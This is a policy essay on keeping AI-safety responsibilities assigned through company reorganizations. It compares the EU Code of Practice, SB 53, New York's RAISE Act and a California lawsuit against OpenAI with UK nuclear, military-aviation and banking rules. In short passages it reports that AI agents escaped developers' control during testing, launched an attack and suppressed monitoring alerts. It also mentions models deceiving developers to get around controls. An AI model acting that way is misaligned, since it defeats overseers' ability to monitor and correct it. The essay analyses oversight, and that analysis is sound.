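The European Union's AI Act directly requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks of large-scale harm, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons or humans losing control of it. In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice that companies can sign and follow to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

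In the eighth commitment of that chapter, signatories promise to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the company. The Code distinguishes four kinds of responsibility, and for each it describes an arrangement that the Commission will presume to be good enough:

| Responsibility | What it involves | Arrangement presumed good enough |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risks | A committee of the board, or another independent body |
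| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, with managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with that work and checking it, including conducting risk assessments | At least one executive who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | Telling the board or another independent body whether the work is adequate | Somebody such as a head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate |

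The Code also requires signatories to give these people the resources they need, including staff, money, access to information and computing power, and it makes the company's management responsible for overseeing how much they get. Such a rule would have been useful to the Superalignment team in 2024, though each company still judges what is appropriate.

The commitment closely matches three of the four tests: a named holder, enough staff and compute, and someone who would notice. It is weaker on the fourth, the decision right. Signatories promise not to go ahead with a model whose risks they find unacceptable, but the Code does not specify who decides whether the risks are unacceptable or whether anyone else can veto the release.

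OpenAI's July reorganization also fits poorly with the table, because it put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. An executive with both jobs is well placed to own the risks but does not fit the Code's model for monitoring them, in which the monitor should not run research. Saachi Jain runs safety systems, but she reports to Glaese. The chief compliance officer or the general counsel might do the monitoring, since both have a role in the company's Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI could also argue that it meets the commitment in some other way, because the Code's arrangements are only a safe route to compliance. The company has not said publicly which executive it considers to be in the monitoring role.

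The Code is also better than SB 53 at catching a problem before the next release. A signatory must explain in its framework how it allocates responsibility, keep that explanation up to date, and reassess the framework every twelve months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its adherence "has been or will be materially undermined". If Larkfield had signed the Code, splitting the Evaluations team without deciding who would take over the biological tests would have met that condition on the day of the split.

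The public might never hear about it, though. Signatories give the Commission's AI Office the full framework and its updates within five business days, but they need only publish a summary, and only where that helps to deal with the risks. Outsiders in California have a document to compare with the company's behaviour, while Europe relies mostly on officials to make that comparison.

Those officials have had the power to impose fines since August 2026. The maximum is 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI or Google, that is far more than California's $1 million. The fine is for breaking the AI Act, not the Code. A company can leave the Code and try to satisfy the Act some other way, but it would have to explain its own arrangements to the AI Office without any presumption of compliance.

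### New York and Washington

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. New York's law is still stricter in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million each.

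It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, who had to start registering in November 2026. The register should make changes of ownership easier to follow. For example, an official with a file on xAI LLC would have an obvious reason to write to SpaceX when the company's name changed.

Congress could override some of these state laws, but had not done so by early December 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes the federal attempts so far as an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute. The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. These areas cover most of SB 53, so the bill's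 effect on that law would depend largely on what counts as new.

One of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed in November that only weaker state laws be preempted and stricter ones remain in force. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that a Utah legislator objected to a provision that would block state rules for three years, a period he called "a lifetime in AI". A framework that binds a company under state law could therefore become voluntary again in a year or two, even if the company doesn't change the text.

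### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the July attack on Hugging Face. The complaint's caption cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisances. Bonta did not base the case on SB 53.

The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising robust monitoring and secure test environments while removing safeguards from the models it was experimenting with. In the complaint's opening paragraphs, the state claims that OpenAI broke "its own internal policies" but does not identify the policies or mention the Preparedness Framework. Because the context is cybersecurity during testing, the state may mean isolation and monitoring rules that OpenAI never published as part of a framework.

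The same paragraphs contain nothing about how many safety staff OpenAI had or how it had reorganized them. Bonta blames an "internal culture" that put growth and speed ahead of safety. If the case goes to trial, the fact that OpenAI closed teams and their leaders left could become evidence about that culture. But culture is hard to prove, and a company can have a bad one even when every safety post is filled.

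SB 53 would have been an awkward basis for the suit, because it may not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and a catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth involves a model that deceives its developer to get around controls and so materially increases catastrophic risk, but it does not cover deception in a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face attack came out of a cybersecurity test and hurt nobody physically.

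SB 53 lets the attorney general collect penalties, while the older laws also let him ask a judge to order changes to how OpenAI works. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state is asking for injunctions, the return of money or property, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. An injunction would bind OpenAI however it arranged its teams, much like the terms it agreed to with two attorneys general in 2025. The Unfair Competition Law also covers any "unlawful" business practice, so a prosecutor can use it to enforce other statutes, and the state might still bring SB 53 into the case that way. Because the Unfair Competition Law applies to every business, the case would probably survive the FRONTIER Act, which leaves generally applicable laws in place.

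OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with misaligned model activity since the attack, and that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. According to the Associated Press, he pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its new system for identifying agents that depart from the company's instructions.

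The two sides disagree most sharply about transparency. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on any of these claims.

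The dispute over subpoenas matters beyond this case because a state that has trouble finding out how often OpenAI lost control of its agents would have at least as much trouble finding out whether anyone was responsible for monitoring them on a particular day in May.

### Insiders

Employees are the most likely to know that a duty has lapsed, and SB 53 gives strong protection to those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe the company has violated the law, it may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. A company that breaks its own framework violates the law, so SB 53 would protect a biologist in such a role at Larkfield who reported that the company had stopped the tests and released a model without them.

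If an employee shows that reporting a concern probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. The employee can recover legal fees and ask for an emergency order, and the judge deciding on that order must consider how the dismissal might discourage colleagues from reporting. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and tell officers and directors about reports every quarter, except any officer or director accused in them.

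Reorganizations create two difficulties, however, and the first is timing. Closing a team is usually not a violation, so an employee who objects before the company has released anything untested has to show instead that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger". Few people can show that from a reorganization alone.

The other is that the law protects people according to their jobs. Suppose Larkfield moves the biologist to a product team, where she is no longer responsible for assessing these risks. She may know better than anyone that the tests have stopped, but she may no longer be a covered employee. California's general whistleblower law would still protect her if she reported a breach of SB 53. It is less likely to protect her if she warned of a danger that broke no rule, although SB 53 would have protected that warning in her old job. Legislators could fix this by covering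 anyone who had held such a job in the previous two years or so.

Employees' reports to the state are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027 the attorney general will publish a yearly summary that anonymizes and combines the reports, so outsiders may learn that an employee reported a lapse, but not which company was involved.

### Officials and raters

The quarterly summaries to the Office of Emergency Services may be the most useful routine check in SB 53, for the same reason that OpenAI's old monthly report was useful. If an official expects a summary in June and none arrives, someone should ask why. But the developer can choose a longer schedule, and it only has to summarize whatever assessments it did, so it could submit a thin summary on time. The official would learn who had assessed the models only if the company chose to include that information.

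Published ratings of frameworks also cover duty-holders. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria in four areas, including governance, which covers who owns risks and who audits the work. No company scored above 35%. But the graders worked from documents, so if Larkfield named a head of safety in its framework, it would earn marks and keep them after she resigned. A rating is therefore most useful before a reorganization, as a way to shame companies into naming somebody.

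The Future of Life Institute's index assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents, and it has faulted them for unclear decision authority. But it depends on what companies disclose and comes out only once or twice a year, so a team could close and its tests lapse between editions.

### The assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI announced its agreements with four outside assessors in the same week that California sued. They will work more closely with its models than any official or rater does. ITPro describes what each will do:

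- **Apollo Research** will examine whether selected models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. It will see training data, flagged behaviour and records of interventions.
- **Goodfire** will analyse models during training, to help find and fix problems. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, but it will also publish findings.
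- **METR** will run two separate assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring.
- **Transluce** will study the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training, and look for what is missing or could be better.

Goodfire's work is about models. Apollo and METR will also look at OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring, and Transluce will also look at the quality of its tests. These three could therefore discover that a task had been done badly or not at all, but none of them has the job of establishing who was responsible for it.

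The assessors might find out anyway, because they can talk to the researchers and engineers responsible for the work. A METR employee could ask who reviews the monitoring alerts at weekends, and a long silence might suggest that nobody does. Apollo's access to intervention records is probably the most promising route, because the records should show whether a person did anything after an alert and how long it took. That evidence would have been valuable in July, when OpenAI, by its own account, learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The monitoring itself also needs checking, since the state has noted, according to the Associated Press, that OpenAI reported in October finding that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts.

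All of this depends on contracts that OpenAI can presumably end or decline to renew. The assessors could also lose their best contacts in a reorganization and would then have to work out for themselves whom to ask.

OpenAI says the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026. The companies agreed to independent assessments of their safety controls. According to Forbes' *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs* (2026), they also accepted an external auditor and a board committee. Auditors normally ask who operates each control and who checks it, so these audits could become the closest outside look at duty-holders in American AI companies. But the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A signatory could satisfy much of it by hiring an auditor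 to confirm that its controls exist on paper, and no signatory is known to have published an audit that goes further.

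## How nuclear, aviation and financial rules carry duties through reorganization

California does not require an AI developer to assess a reorganization before carrying it out, and the EU's Code of Practice requires this only indirectly. British rules in other industries go further. The operator of a nuclear site must show that a restructuring is safe before starting it, the armed forces name the officers who are accountable for the safety of their aircraft, and a bank must be able to tell its regulators which senior manager is responsible for what.

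### Nuclear sites

Running a nuclear site in Britain requires a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), and breaching a licence condition is an offence. Condition 36, quoted in ONR's 2026 guide for inspectors, *LC 36*, requires the operator to keep enough money and staff to run the site safely. The operator must also control any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety, classify such changes by their significance, and document why each one is safe. ONR can order the operator to halt a change, which then cannot resume without ONR's consent.

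To assess a change, an operator needs a record of its current organization, which the industry calls the nuclear baseline. It lists every post that could affect nuclear safety, with the staffing and skills each needs. Operators may not assume that their existing structure is adequate. Inspectors also check whether the people in these posts can realistically do the work, since they may be overloaded.

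ONR's *Organisational change* (2024) describes how operators usually grade changes:

| Category | Harm if the change goes wrong | Examples | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Major | Sale or merger of the operator; large-scale outsourcing of a safety function | Waits for ONR's formal agreement |
| 2 | Significant | A change to a whole department; a large cut to a safety team | Tells ONR at least 20 working days ahead, and waits if ONR decides to review it |
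| 3 | Minor | A small cut to a team; moving responsibilities between departments | Documents a risk assessment and a plan, and records the change in a register that inspectors sample |
| 4 | Negligible | Staff leaving after a project ends | Records it in the same register |

A nuclear operator has to grade a change by the harm it could do if handled badly, without counting planned precautions. Otherwise, any manager could get a low grade by promising a careful handover. Borderline cases go into the higher category. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) also warns against "salami slicing", which means dividing a big change into small ones that each look harmless.

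The rules also cover the board. One of ONR's examples of a risky change is demoting the head of safety to a post below board level. Replacing one person with a similar one doesn't normally count as a change, because a different licence condition covers competence, but several replacements in the same area do.

For the more serious changes, the operator also lists what must be in place before anyone moves. It then watches for early signs of strain, such as overtime and maintenance backlogs, and reviews the result afterwards. If the stakes are high, it may need to stay able to reverse the change for a while.

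The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects to use its power to halt a change only rarely. Its right to agree to a Category 1 change in advance is weaker in law, because it comes from procedures that the operator writes and ONR accepts. ONR describes such rights as administrative arrangements with no formal legal basis.

### Chemical plants and other major hazards

In 1992 a fire at the Hickson & Welch chemical works in Castleford killed five employees while workers were cleaning a vessel that contained unstable sludge. The company had recently reorganized, and the inexperienced team leaders who arranged the cleaning reported to an overworked manager.

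*Organisational change and major accident hazards*, a 2003 information sheet from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses this fire to explain why companies should assess reorganizations as carefully as changes to equipment. Its advice covers the process from planning to monitoring the results, and it recommends two exercises for assessing the risks.

In the first, called mapping, the company lists everyone the change will affect and everything they do, including paperwork, emergency roles and the time each task takes. It then checks that someone in the new organization will do each task and adds up each person's workload. HSE calls this work "painstaking". Staff have to take part because some of what they do is not written down.

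The other exercise tests the new organization against plausible emergencies. A structure that works in normal operations may fail when one person has to handle two problems at once.

HSE also recommends that independent experts challenge the plan, since managers who favour a reorganization are unlikely to be objective about it. Because the effects can be slow to appear, it recommends that the company schedule a further review six months to a year later. The guidance is not compulsory, but employers who follow it will meet their general legal duties. However, operators of the most hazardous chemical sites must revise their safety reports to regulators when a reorganization could significantly affect the control of major accidents.

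### Military aircraft after the Nimrod crash

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), attributes the accident partly to a reorganization.

In the chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, Haddon-Cave traces the problems to a 1998 defence review. The part of the Ministry of Defence that maintained aircraft had to cut its costs by 20% over about five years while merging and restructuring. By mid-2002 it had launched more than 900 cost-cutting initiatives. Haddon-Cave found that the cuts and changes were "a significant causal factor" in the loss of the aircraft, because they distracted the people responsible for checking its safety and weakened the system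 meant to catch their mistakes.

The ministry had gradually dismantled that system. In the 1990s a senior officer, the Chief Engineer, had overall responsibility for whether RAF aircraft were fit to fly. Five officers worked full time on audits under the Chief Engineer and a deputy. Any manager who was not an engineer had to have engineers in the posts directly above and below. The ministry later abolished the Chief Engineer's post and ended the full audits.

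In 2002 the ministry merged the RAF's flight safety inspectorate into a new centre for all the armed forces. The RAF then reduced its own flight safety staff, apparently believing that the new centre would do the inspectorate's work. The duty lapsed, partly because the centre had no authority to inspect below headquarters level. By 2005 the centre itself was warning that outsiders could not easily tell "who is responsible for what".

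In 1998, a review team had also warned that the Nimrod force was overstretched, but officials dismissed its concerns as uninformed crew-room comment.

The government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations and set up the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) in April 2010, according to the MAA's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014). The MAA's rules make officers called duty holders personally accountable for the risk to life from the aircraft they operate. Duty holders sit at three levels, from the heads of the services down to officers such as station commanders.

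The old system failed because safety depended on organizations the responsible person didn't control. *RA1020*, the regulation on duty holders, addresses this by requiring duty holders to identify the organizations that support them and tell each one its responsibilities. Duty holders must also challenge any action by those organizations that could undermine the case that the aircraft is safe, and appoint people to certain posts, such as chief air engineer.

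### Banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, a UK parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or blaming collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) enforce it.

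The regulators keep a list of prescribed responsibilities, such as the bank's defences against financial crime. The bank must keep each one assigned to a senior manager whom the regulators have approved. Managers may share a responsibility only if the bank can justify it, for example during a job share or a handover. A large firm must also have a senior manager with overall responsibility for each part of its business, including parts the list doesn't mention.

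Banks send regulators a written statement of each senior manager's responsibilities. They also keep a responsibilities map, a single document that shows who answers for what and to whom. If a bank splits a department, it must update the map and send new statements for any managers whose responsibilities have changed significantly.

AI developers could most easily copy the rules on handover. The FCA Handbook requires a bank to take reasonable steps to give a new senior manager the information they could reasonably expect to need. The FCA wants handover notes to contain opinions and judgements as well as facts, and to identify what deserves attention first. At Larkfield, the new head of safety would have learned from such a note about her predecessor's informal understanding on borderline models.

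If the bank breaks a rule, the regulators can punish the manager responsible for that area, but they must show that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. An earlier version of the law would have made managers prove that they had. The Treasury announced in October 2015, a few months before the regime began, that it would drop this requirement.

### Do the rules work?

There is limited evidence that these rules work. Serious nuclear accidents are so rare in Britain that their absence can't show whether Condition 36 prevents them. ONR rarely uses its power to halt a change, which could mean that operators plan well, or only that they have learned to write documents that satisfy inspectors.

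The Nimrod crash is some indirect evidence for the rules. Haddon-Cave notes that Condition 36 took effect in April 2000, after incidents at the Dounreay nuclear site, but the Ministry of Defence had no equivalent until 2006. An assessment in 2000 would at least have required somebody to write down what might happen if a 20% cut and a restructuring happened together. He thinks senior officers should have done one anyway, as a matter of common sense. But the treatment of the 1998 warning suggests that some of them might have read the assessment and gone ahead with the changes.

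The MAA External Audit Panel later checked how the government was carrying out the recommendations. It found that duty holders understood risk to life and that the idea appeared to be embedded, though more work remained. This is evidence about attitudes, not accidents.

Similarly, when the PRA evaluated the Senior Managers Regime in 2020, around 95% of the firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved individuals' behaviour, although firms are unlikely to tell their regulator otherwise.

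A failure at TSB, a British bank, is more revealing. Its new Spanish owner moved it off its former parent's computer systems in 2018, and many customers could not use their accounts. The regulators later fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the PRA also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure the bank supervised its main supplier properly. The regime had been in force for two years when the failure happened, but naming a responsible manager did not prevent it. It did let the regulators establish afterwards whose job the supervision had been, which the commission could not do for much of what went wrong in 2008.

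Critics complain most about paperwork. The nuclear industry's guide to these assessments, the Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025), runs to 81 pages. In July 2025 the Treasury and the financial regulators consulted on simplifying the Senior Managers Regime, and the government hoped to halve the burden on firms. Documents can also give false comfort. The Nimrod's safety case missed obvious risks, yet Haddon-Cave recalled in a 2013 speech (Judiciary UK, *Piper 25 Oil & Gas UK Conference*) that the ministry had outsourced the work and received a large amount of paper certifying that the aircraft was safe.

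The other complaint is that these systems find someone to blame. *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, a self-published web page and so a weak source, argues that Haddon-Cave held named officers responsible for failings that began in the 1980s. It also claims they had no right of reply, although the published chapter quotes long interviews with some of them.

Haddon-Cave's own evidence contains a better version of this complaint. Sir Malcolm Pledger, who took over the maintenance organization in 2002, inherited the 20% target and testified that he had "no idea" whether it was achievable. He believed a new appointee could only "salute smartly and get on with it". Haddon-Cave thought Pledger should have objected. Whoever is right, holding someone accountable for a risk they have no real power to refuse seems unfair and is unlikely to make anyone safer. This falls under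 the decision rights test, one of the four, which neither a map nor a handover note can satisfy.

### Larkfield splits its testing team

Suppose Larkfield wants to split up its nine evaluators. Three will test models for hacking ability in the security department, three will run the biological tests in the product division, and three will join research, where they will test how well models can do AI research. The team's leader will become an ordinary hacking tester. Management expects the change to take a week.

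HSE's mapping exercise would come first, as the other questions depend on it:

| Task | Who does it now | Who does it after the split |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests | Three evaluators | The same three |
| Biological tests | Three evaluators | The same three |
| Tests of AI research ability | Three evaluators | The same three |
| Training special versions of each model to reveal its full abilities | One hacking tester, for the whole team | The same tester, but only for hacking |
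| Combining the results for the head of safety | The team leader | Nobody |
| Looking for dangers that span two subjects | Everyone, at a weekly meeting | Nobody |
| Answering weekend alerts | Each evaluator, one weekend in nine | Each evaluator, one weekend in three |

An organization chart would show only the top three rows, where nothing has gone wrong.

HSE's guidance would then have Larkfield work through an emergency scenario, such as a model due for release on Monday giving a strange biological result on Friday evening. To check the result, the biologists need the tester who trains the special versions, but after the split she works in security and has her own deadline. Under the current structure, the team leader would decide whose work should wait. After the split, only the chief executive would have authority over both groups, and the chief executive wants the release to go ahead.

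Under the nuclear rules, Larkfield would have to grade the change. ONR's examples don't settle the grade, since they put moving responsibilities between departments in Category 3, a change to a whole department in Category 2, and one that involves several divisions in Category 1. The cautious choice is at least Category 2, because a badly handled split could lead Larkfield to release a dangerous model that everyone thought was safe. Moving the groups separately in March, May and July would not lower the grade, even if a manager described the split as three Category 3 transfers of three people each. Larkfield has no regulator to notify, but it could give its three independent directors 20 working days to object.

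Larkfield's head of safety will still answer for whether a model has crossed a threshold, but none of the nine testers will work for her. If she were a duty holder under the military rules, she would have to tell the security, product and research departments in writing what she needs from each, and object if one of them cut it. If the RAF's old rule about engineers applied to biologists, the head of product, who is not a biologist, would need a specialist directly below him to manage the biological testers and another directly above him, where Larkfield has its chief executive. Larkfield could avoid this by putting the biologists in security.

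A bank would have to decide which senior manager was responsible for testing as a whole. Splitting that responsibility among three department heads would be hard to justify, because nobody would be responsible for dangers that span two subjects. The team leader would also write a handover note. In it, she might warn that one set of biology questions had leaked onto the internet, so a high score on it now means little, and that she doesn't trust the newest hacking test.

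Larkfield could do all this in a few days. It might then go ahead with the split but keep the team leader as a coordinator who reports to the head of safety, reserve two days a week of the shared tester's time for the biologists, and pay for weekend cover. It might instead decide that the split isn't worth the trouble. Managers would see that as a drawback of the process, but it could equally be a sign that the process is working.

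### What AI frameworks contain

Few of these controls appear in the published frameworks:

| Control | Nearest equivalent at AI developers |
|---|---|
| Assess a reorganization before making it | None known |
| Grade reorganizations by their significance | None known |
| Warn an outsider in advance | OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general, which are outside its framework and cover only changes to its governance |
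| Maintain a post permanently | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Publish a list of who is responsible for what | Parts of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework |
| Write handover notes | None known |
| Review the effects some months later | Yearly reviews of frameworks, not tied to any reorganization |

Companies may do some of this privately. OpenAI may have mapped every task before it rearranged its safety teams in July 2026, but its framework did not require it to.

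### Objections to borrowing the rules

Much of the force of the British rules comes from regulators' power to refuse. The Office for Nuclear Regulation can stop a reorganization, and the financial regulators can reject a bank's choice of senior manager. No regulator licenses AI developers, so a developer that promised to assess its own reorganizations would also judge whether its assessments were adequate.

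This is a serious limit, but HSE's guidance isn't backed by a licence, and companies can still use the mapping exercise. A developer could also send its assessments to its independent directors or outside assessors. If it wrote the procedure into the framework it publishes under California's SB 53, the developer would be legally required to follow it. That would solve part of the problem, but a cautious lawyer would advise leaving the procedure out to avoid the obligation.

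AI companies also change much faster than nuclear sites. In 2026, some developers reorganized their safety staff more than once in a summer. A rule that takes twenty working days, or about a month, could even delay improvements, such as Anthropic's decision to move more than 100 people into safety work.

A shorter notice period would deal with most of this, and developers could assess genuine emergencies afterwards. The nuclear rules are also more flexible than their reputation suggests. Operators can usually make minor changes without telling the regulator in advance, as long as they assess the changes and record them in a register, and ONR accepts that a company building a new site may not get its organization "right first time". Frequent change is arguably a reason to have such a register, since nobody in the Nimrod case was tracking the combined effect of many changes.

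For small firms, the burden could be disproportionate. A developer with 40 employees can't appoint a full-time manager of organizational change, and may have nobody senior who is independent of the decision. British regulators already make allowances, with fewer prescribed responsibilities for smaller banks and a simpler process, accepted by ONR, at low-hazard sites. Adjusting for hazard, as ONR does, suits AI better than adjusting for size, because a small company with a dangerous model needs more care than a large company without one. At Larkfield's size, the table of tasks fits on a page. If a company lacks independent experts, HSE suggests using outside ones.

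The hardest objection is that AI developers have no baseline for adequate staffing. A nuclear operator can work out which staff it needs from a detailed analysis of how its plant could fail. An AI developer has no comparable way to know whether it needs three biological testers or thirty, so it cannot show that its present team is adequate, let alone a reorganized one. It can still record what its people do now. Larkfield cannot learn from such a record whether its testing was ever good enough, but it will see that nobody is due to combine the results after the split.
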